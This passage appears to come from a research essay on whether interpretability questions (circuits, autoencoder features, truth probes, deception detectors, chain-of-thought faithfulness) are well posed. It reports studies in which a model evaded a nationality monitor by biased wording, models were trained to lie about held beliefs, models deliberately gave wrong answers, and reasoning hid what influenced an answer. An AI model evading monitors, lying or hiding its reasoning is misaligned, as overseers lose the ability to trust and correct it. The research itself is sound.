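$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; q(\theta) = q(\theta')$$

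An estimand is identifiable when no two of its values give the same distribution of data. The satellite's problem fails this condition because a solid planet and a hollow one produce the same readings. Identifiability depends on both the kind of data and the assumptions, so a quantity can be identifiable from interventions but not from observation.

For a worked example, suppose that a stereotype raises a model's score for "she" by $a$ and knowledge of usage raises it by $b$, but each measurement shows only the sum of the two, plus noise:

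$$y_i = a + b + \epsilon_i$$

This is the case of perfectly correlated causes from the regression example. Before the experiment, the researcher treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, each following a bell curve with variance 1. The noise also has variance 1. After $n$ measurements, the remaining variances are

$$\text{Var}(a+b) = \frac{2}{2n+1}, \qquad \text{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2n+1)}$$

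The second formula never falls below one half. The effect $a$ is half the sum of the two effects plus half their difference, and the measurements provide information only about the sum. The difference keeps its variance of 2, so half of it contributes $2/4 = 1/2$ to the variance of $a$ however large $n$ becomes. The table gives the uncertainties as standard deviations.

| Measurements | Uncertainty about $a+b$ | Uncertainty about $a$ |
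|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.709 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.707 |

After 100 measurements, the researcher knows the sum to within about 0.1, but the uncertainty about $a$ has fallen only from 1 to 0.71 and can never go below 0.707. Even that fall depends on the starting assumptions. If a colleague starts by assuming that $b$ is close to zero, with a variance of 0.01, enough of the same data will reduce the colleague's uncertainty about $a$ to about 0.1. If the sum is 2, the researcher will estimate $a$ at 1 and the colleague will estimate it at 1.98, and measuring the sum again will not narrow that gap.

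The first kind of data leaves the question about $a$ underdetermined, but the question isn't ill-posed, because another kind of data could settle it. If the researcher finds a way to switch off the second effect and takes 100 measurements of $a$ alone, the uncertainty falls to about 0.1. A model with $a=2$ and $b=0$ would behave differently from one with $a=0$ and $b=2$ if either effect were switched off. If nobody could say how the two models would differ, the question would have failed the previous check.

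### Counting circuits in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability researchers avoid this problem because they can read every number in a network. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

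They followed two strategies that researchers also use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and kept the parts that always gave the right output. For each one, they listed every way of reading the neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fit the activations.

The other strategy was to start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Each group of neurons was tested by replacing its activations with those from another input. The group passed only if, in every trial, the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

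| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Interpretations consistent with each circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Algorithms that fit perfectly, of the two tested | 2 |
| Locations for those two algorithms | 159 |

That makes over 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because some of the explanations hardly differ. An appendix lists the results for a second XOR network, where the tests ruled out all but four of 56 candidate algorithms. One of the four computes "at least one input is 1, and they are not both 1". Another computes "it is false that both are 1 or neither is". These two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. The remaining two form a similar pair, with a redundant step added. Some real disagreement about location remains, since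 either of two neurons can represent "at least one input is 1".

Many interpretations of a circuit also differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit of the second network, two interpretations agree about every neuron except the output neuron. If $P$ and $Q$ are the values of the two neurons before it, the output neuron computes "not $P$" on one interpretation and "$Q$ and not $P$" on the other. These differ only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which no combination of inputs produces. Even unlimited ordinary inputs would therefore not distinguish the interpretations, but a researcher could force both neurons to 0 and see how the output neuron responds.

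The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 under the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the algorithm strategy. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models learn many tasks, which may constrain their explanations more tightly, but Méloux and colleagues are right that this needs evidence. In the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

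"Which circuit computes XOR in this network?" presupposes that exactly one does. For the first network, the corrective answer is that 85 do. This differs from the two-effects example, where $a$ has one true value but the data don't determine it. Méloux and colleagues have tested every part of the network on the whole task, and more tests of the same kind would not make one of the 85 circuits the answer.

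Researchers can ask whether a given circuit suffices without assuming it is the only one that does, and the answer is yes for each of the 85. They can also ask which neurons appear in every sufficient circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers routinely write about discovering "the circuit" for a task, which assumes there is only one. Even a search for the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of a behaviour, like Veloso and Schütze's, can return one circuit without showing that it is the only one of that size.

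Perhaps only one of the 85 circuits produces the behavior in the intact network, since a circuit that succeeds by itself may contribute little when everything else is running. That possibility is worth investigating, but it is a separate question from whether each circuit can succeed by itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would also require an account of the components a circuit leaves out. These standards might rule out many candidates, whereas preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out in their experiments.

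They also consider the reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts and controls the behaviour. Whether this is enough depends on the purpose. Any of the 85 circuits can be used to predict the output, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know whether another circuit can still produce it after they remove the first.

### Methods flexible enough to fit anything

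Researchers can't test every subset of neurons in a language model, so they train a function, called an alignment map, to find where an algorithm's steps are located. The map rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. Researchers then swap one variable between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and check the model's output against the algorithm's. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations.

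Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm that gives the right outputs can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- no layer loses information about the input
- every layer has some activations that would produce each output
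- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations then identify the input exactly. A flexible enough map can convert them into whatever variables the algorithm needs, and convert those variables back into activations that give the predicted output.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect even for untrained models with random parameters. Since an untrained model cannot do the task, the trained map must have supplied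 much of the computation.

Two results make the problem less severe. The maps failed on test sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so a perfect score on familiar names can come from memorisation. Linear maps also followed the model's own progress more closely, and approached perfect alignment only once training had finished. This makes them seem more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this impression formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

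The question "Does this model implement this algorithm?" is therefore too loose if any map between the two counts. A researcher can instead ask whether a linear map aligns them and still works on new names, and the answer could be no. Answering this wouldn't establish whether the model stores the information linearly, which would need separate evidence.

### Features that change with the random seed

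Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since they can learn different features depending on the seed, the number that sets their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones).

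Two autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model with different seeds shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear and accurate descriptions. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that these features were unusual.

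Larger autoencoders tend to have a smaller share of features that match between training seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched in an autoencoder with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest also allowed twice as many features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features reduces the overlap too, so size may not explain the whole drop.

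Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the number of features instead of the seed. They asked whether autoencoders find a unique, complete set of indivisible features. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, so it had been missing information.

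To test whether an autoencoder's features could be divided, researchers trained a second autoencoder on them. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and Germany. Overall, such parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the original features, so the breakdown is far from exact.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why this might happen. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six features and describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one could learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with just one. Training penalises every active feature, so it favours the second description. The network is the same in both cases, and asking whether it "really" has a blue-square feature assumes that one description is privileged.

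The same applies to "Is this the bias feature?" One autoencoder might have a single feature for gender stereotypes about jobs, while a larger one has separate features for nurses and engineers. If Templeton and colleagues had trained their autoencoder with another seed and found no feature for awareness of gender bias in professions, Claude would have been the same model. The question "Does steering along this direction change the pronoun?" has an answer whichever seed produced the direction.

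### Scores on untrained networks

One response to these results is to trust a feature if it has a clear meaning. Researchers often measure this by having a language model describe the feature and then use the description to predict which texts will activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random parameters. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on interpretability and on reconstructing activations as autoencoders for the trained Pythia models.

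*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

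A good score on an untrained network can be correct, because such a network still turns different words into different activations. A feature could accurately detect the word "nurse" in it, but that would show nothing about what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine comparison, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. In the nurse example, a researcher could check whether a supposed bias feature also appears in a copy of the model with random weights. If it does, it probably detects particular words.

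### What stays the same

Autoencoders can differ in their single features and still have something larger in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar one. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which look worse, because the two studies used different models and matching rules.

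The unstable features were also active less often, and removing them hardly affected how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as they did stable ones. Many responded to punctuation or word fragments. A GPT-2 with random weights yielded few stable features, but its features could still get high interpretability scores, so stability separated a trained model from an untrained one where those scores did not.

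Together, the unstable features from one seed covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each autoencoder describes the region with different axes, as two maps of a town might use grids at different angles. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in many different directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the autoencoders still found roughly the right region.

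This artificial case had a right answer, because Gerasimov and colleagues had created the 20 features themselves. A further analysis recovered some of them by using examples with only one unstable feature active, so features that differ between seeds may still correspond to something definite. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, partly because the shared region is large. By one measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and two regions of that size would overlap a good deal anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

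Algorithms may also be more stable than the components that carry them out. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tigges and colleagues, among others, in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, even when the components changed. This is encouraging for applying a finding to a new model. But finding the same algorithm repeatedly doesn't rule out others that also fit, as both candidates did in the first XOR network.

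### Plotting disagreement against sample size

Outside toy networks, researchers can rarely prove that a quantity is identifiable. They can look for signs by estimating it several times at increasing sample sizes and plotting how far the estimates disagree. In a simple case, the standard deviation between estimates from $n$ prompts is

$$D(n) = \sqrt{f^2 + \frac{c^2}{n}}$$

where $c$ reflects ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and $f$ is a floor that no amount of data removes. The table compares two invented cases with $c = 1$.

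| Prompts | Disagreement with no floor | Disagreement with a floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.050 |

With 100 prompts, disagreement that will keep shrinking looks almost the same as disagreement that will level off, so a researcher needs to measure it at several sample sizes. If it keeps shrinking at about the expected rate, that suggests evidence is missing. If it levels off, more of the same data is unlikely to help.

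Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of text used to train the autoencoders from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The last tenfold increase in data lowered it by only about two percentage points. The share of stable features was still rising slowly, so more training would have resolved some of the disagreement, but apparently not all of it.

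Paulo and Belrose also found a curve that seems to level off, but it plots the share of features that appear in only one autoencoder against the number of seeds rather than the amount of data. Their result suggests that training more autoencoders would keep turning up new features. It doesn't show that more data would fail to help, and in their experiments longer training did increase the overlap between autoencoders.

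### Finding the cause of a plateau

A plateau can mean that the quantity isn't identifiable, that all runs of one method share an error, or that researchers are measuring several constructs under one name. To find out which, a researcher can change one thing at a time.

| What changes between estimates | Likely cause of a plateau | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| only the seed | several answers fit the data equally well | whether the runs really do fit equally well, and whether another kind of data brings them together |
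| only the method | an error shared by all runs of one method | whether each method finds an answer that the researcher has planted |
| only the definition | several constructs | whether each definition gives a stable answer by itself |

When only the seed changes, the researcher should first compare how well the runs fit. Training can get stuck at a poor solution, so the answer from a run that fits clearly worse than the others deserves less weight. If all the runs fit equally well but disagree, the data don't identify the answer. The next step is to add a different kind of data, as in the two-effects example, where switching off one effect separated $a$ from $b$. It also helps to look for a coarser quantity the runs agree on. In that example it was the sum, and for the autoencoders it may be the region a group of features covers.

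If each method gives consistent results but the results differ between methods, at least one method may have a built-in error. The researcher can test this on a network where the answer is known in advance, such as the small model suggested earlier, trained on invented text about a made-up occupation. A method is faulty if it misses the association planted in that text, or if it finds a learned stereotype in a random network.

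This procedure can't detect an error that all the methods share. If they all assume that the model stores information linearly and it doesn't, they could agree closely and all be wrong. Agreement can also come from a shared starting assumption, for example if everyone in the two-effects example had assumed that $b$ was close to zero.

A plateau between definitions is the easiest to recognise. In the nurse example, the model's share of "she" was 0.9. That is 0.4 away from the reference for a researcher who chose 0.5, and zero away for one who chose 0.9. Larger samples make both estimates more precise but leave the gap between them at about 0.4, because that is the difference between the two references.

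## Belief, deception and faithful reasoning as further cases

Questions about belief, deception and faithful reasoning can also be ill-posed, though they don't all fail the same check. These concepts sound more like plain facts about a model than bias does. Bias is partly a criticism, so a question about it needs a norm.

### Reading truth from activations

Researchers train a truth probe to tell true statements from false ones. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the examples "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true, and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled false. The probe receives only the model's activations for each sentence, not the sentence itself.

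Recent probes are good at separating new true statements from new false ones. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction to Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions. The probability that a true statement scored higher than a false one (the AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.94 and 1.00. But with a threshold that let through only 1% of false statements, the probe recognised about half of the true ones in the median model.

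Earlier probes failed at a more basic task, classifying negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes from 2023 that were over 80% accurate on common facts. Their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the result depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true, but in the middle layers they worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Perhaps the early layers represent only the association between "Paris" and "capital of France". Whether a probe works on negated statements was unknown because evidence was missing, and experiments provided that evidence.

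### Consistency without belief

People can label only statements whose truth they know, and they would also like to know what a model believes about the rest. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. The researcher writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

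$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many things besides knowledge pass this test. For any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The probabilities add up to one and the smaller of them is zero, so the total score is zero, which is the best possible. More questions would not help, because the proof works for any number of them.

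The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might still never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore took prompts about film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. On activations from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods mostly detected the random word, and so did contrast-consistent search from many of its random starting points. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods learned to detect that opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, since a simulated character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

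Labels rule out the possibility that a probe tracks Alice's opinion, but it may still track something that coincides with truth more often. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers have to test probes on settled facts, most of which are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A researcher can separate truth from popular belief by including common misconceptions. Separating truth from what scientists accept is harder, because it requires false claims that scientists accept, and a well-informed model would probably get those wrong too. A researcher could separate the two by training a small model on invented text, for example text describing an experiment whose result contradicts what its fictional scientists say.

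### What else a belief needs

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling an internal representation a belief:

- accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know
- coherence: it treats a statement and its negation as opposites, and gives rephrasings the same verdict
- uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

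To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers intervene on it. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Uniformity also depends on the tools researchers have, because a scattered representation that nobody can read today might look uniform with better ones. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, since they want to know when it is fruitful to call something a belief.

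Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. Their example is acceptance, a concept from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act. A lawyer preparing a defence, for example, may accept that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide behaviour and have to fit together. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same in different contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe behaviour while varying the prompt, the earlier conversation and the tools a model can use.

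They are right that probing a list of bare statements can't tell belief from acceptance. This is weaker evidence for their further claim that research should start from behaviour, because a researcher can run the same probe in each of those contexts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) begins to do this by applying truth probes to models playing a role. It used false claims that people of an earlier era believed, and found that the direction separating these claims from other false claims was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. It also warns that its truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than what the model believes.

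The dispute is partly about missing evidence and partly about what "belief" requires, and setting the word aside, as Chalmers recommends, helps to separate the two. Some of the questions that remain have answers, and researchers already know how to look for them: whether the model has a representation that tracks truth, survives negation and changes the output when a researcher alters it, and whether that representation stays the same when the stakes rise. But if a representation passed every test except the last, Friedman and Duede would have reason to call it acceptance, while Herrmann and Levinstein, who leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, could still call it a belief. No further experiment would decide between them. The question "Does the model believe this?" lacks a contrast class, a statement of what belief is being distinguished from. Once researchers specify one,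 most of the remaining work is experimental.

### Why clear examples of deception are scarce

Deception involves a purpose as well as a belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them.

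The shortage is partly practical. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. If so, clear examples may turn up as models become more capable. But the shortage is also partly conceptual, because a researcher with a complete transcript may still not know how to label it.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This got past the monitor, but the model may not have planned to deceive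 anyone.

An apparent lie may also be fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro says they are and describes its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. Under MASK, this would count as dishonest. Yet when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

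Other apparent lies come from following instructions. In one example, a user who claims to be building a bioweapon asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a real deceiver would be unlikely to do.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. By contrast, telling a model in a MASK scenario to stop role-playing nearly always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake.

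These cases are hard to label because we can infer beliefs from actions only when we have some idea of the goals behind them. Suppose the right answer is B and a model says C. It may believe B and want to mislead the user, believe B and be following an instruction, or believe C and want to help. With animals, we can usually assume a goal such as food. With language models, both the belief and the goal are uncertain, and Smith and colleagues think they may be underdetermined in the worst case.

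The explanations still lead to different predictions. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, a reflex becomes more likely. Similarly, a model that lies strategically has less reason to lie once it learns that the user already knows the answer, whereas a reflex should persist. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists changing the incentive to deceive as one of four ways to look for the goals that strategic deception requires. The concept therefore passes the check on independent variation. It still lacks an independent label, meaning a way to establish that an example is deceptive without relying on the sort of detector being tested.

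### Which definition each detector uses

Many researchers study lying instead, because it doesn't require an intention to mislead. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. They tested detectors on 31 open models whose prompts told or encouraged them to lie about trivia. They also trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it.

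One of these models treats every user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French as "je suis allée", the feminine form, but when users ask about their gender, it denies having any information about it. To check that the models held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some of the models on new kinds of task, where the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another.

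The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts stated under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

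The drop looks like a complete failure for the probe in the first row partly because of its threshold. The probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time. Training is not the only cause of the drop, since this probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did poorly when the model got its secret about gender from a prompt instead of training. Small decisions about thresholds can change results a lot. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a code error from an earlier study of the same probe, the share of lies it caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

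A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. They acknowledge a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can detect in at least some setting.

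Other detectors published in 2026 have different targets. *Rift* (2026) studies lies that a model makes up under prompting, and reports an AUC of 1.0 for telling them from truthful answers, even when the prompt asks the model to hide the deception. *DECOR* (2026) judges only the text, using information manipulation theory from communication research. The theory also counts omitting or obscuring information as deception, so a statement can deceive even if every word is true.

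A perfect score in *Rift* is therefore compatible with scores near chance on the trained lies of Cooney and colleagues. The two studies used lies of different origin, different models and different methods. To learn which detector is better, someone would have to run both on the same examples. Testing whether either one detects strategic deception would require the labels that Smith and colleagues say are missing.

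### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. A model might instead reach an answer early and then write a plausible justification.

A common test of faithful reasoning adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges this. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to 10,276 such cases from 12 open models, taken from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026). The first classifier searched for set phrases, the second also used a panel of language models for cases without such a phrase, and the third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the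 hint had served as a reason for the answer.

| Hints | Set phrases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| A user's or expert's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Grading information | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The percentages are the share of cases classified as faithful. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel as classifier and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

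Young's explanation is that the classifiers measure different things, since a model can mention a hint without treating it as a reason. This fits the hints about opinions very well. If Claude were only applying a stricter standard than the panel, it would never accept a case that the panel rejected, and it did so in only 2 of 2,034 cases. But for hints in a question's metadata, it did so in 297 of 1,531 cases. A stricter standard can't explain those, so at least one classifier must also be making mistakes or applying some other standard.

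Whether a model's reasoning appears faithful also depends on which text the researcher checks. Some models produce reasoning that users don't normally see, followed by a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when the hidden reasoning acknowledged a hint, the visible answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

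In other tests, researchers cut the model's reasoning short, paraphrase it, replace it with dots or insert a mistake into it, then check whether the answer changes. They can also make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning and run the same check. These tests measure different properties. A model whose answer did not depend on its reasoning at all would pass the paraphrase test, where the answer should stay the same, but fail the inserted-mistake test, where it should change.

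If the tests measured one property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Among the four editing tests, training on one improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other tests more often, in 24 of 30 and 23 of 25 comparisons. The tests therefore seem to have something in common but aren't interchangeable. These counts include improvements of any size, so they are weak evidence of how much the tests share.

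Studies that compare tests on single explanations find even less agreement. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to written explanations of answers to commonsense questions, and the metrics disagreed on 48.3% of cases on average. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests, more than half in some models. They argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. When models could generate more text, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Even an unmentioned hint could affect the answer by changing the reasoning the model wrote.

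Their distinction shows that we lack a standard for what a faithful account must include. A model carries out billions of calculations for each word, so any readable account leaves out nearly all of them. An omission makes the account unfaithful only if the omitted information should have been there. If the rule were to mention everything whose removal would change the answer, the model would have to mention the word "not" in the question, which nobody expects. People want to hear about the professor's opinion because they would not have expected it to affect the answer, or would object that it did. That is a reasonable standard, but it concerns what readers need to know, so no experiment on the model could establish it.

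*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two links, one from the model's computation to its written reasoning and one from that reasoning to a monitor's verdict. It argues that evidence for one link does not establish the other. For example, a model may write that it will cheat on a test after the decision was made elsewhere in the network. The sentence doesn't explain the decision, but the monitor can still use it as a warning. Conversely, faithful reasoning could be too technical for the monitor to follow.

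Monitoring is the easier of the two to test, because the label can come from outside the reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test, developed by Guan and colleagues, in which the monitor has to detect that a change to the input influenced the model, find a valid route to a correct answer, or notice a property of the behaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task. In the coding task, the model's actions show whether it cheated.

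The question "Is this reasoning faithful?" specifies neither an estimand (a quantity to measure) nor a norm (a standard the reasoning should meet). An experiment can show whether inserting a mistake into the reasoning changes the answer, but to judge whether the account is honest enough, we must first decide what it should include.

### When vagueness is harmless

These checks may seem too strict, since most useful words are vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but "bald" is still useful because most men are clearly bald or clearly not. "Believes" and "deceives" might be useful in the same way.

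The concept of belief is often useful even where it is imprecise. Smith and colleagues imagine arriving at the office and telling a colleague that you left your keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether you believe it's in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket, but your colleague understands you and can predict that you will need to be let in. Similarly, a researcher can test whether a model treats "Paris is in France" as true without deciding exactly how coherent a belief has to be.

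An example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose that 8% of a model's statements are clearly deceptive, 90% are clearly honest and 2% are borderline. The rate of deception is then between 8% and 10%, however we sharpen the definition. A second model with a rate between 20% and 22% is more deceptive under every such definition. The borderline cases matter only if the difference between the models is about as small as the share of borderline cases, or if those cases are the ones we care about.

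In Young's data, the panel and Claude disagreed on 44% of cases with hints about opinions, so the faithfulness rate for those hints depends mainly on the definition. For grading hints, they disagreed on 19% of cases, but their overall rates were only 2.9 points apart because disagreements in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters here therefore holds for comparing average rates, but not for reaching a verdict on each transcript.

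The nurse sentence is a standard example of what people mean by gender bias, not a borderline case of this sort, yet two common norms lead to opposite verdicts on it. Collecting clearer examples wouldn't help, because the norms would conflict on many of those too.

The label "deception" is usually beyond dispute when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead the user. Smith and colleagues warn against relying on such cases alone. A detector that had only learned to notice talk of misleading people would do very well on them, but would miss a model that deceived without writing its plan down.

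## Repairing, splitting or dropping the question

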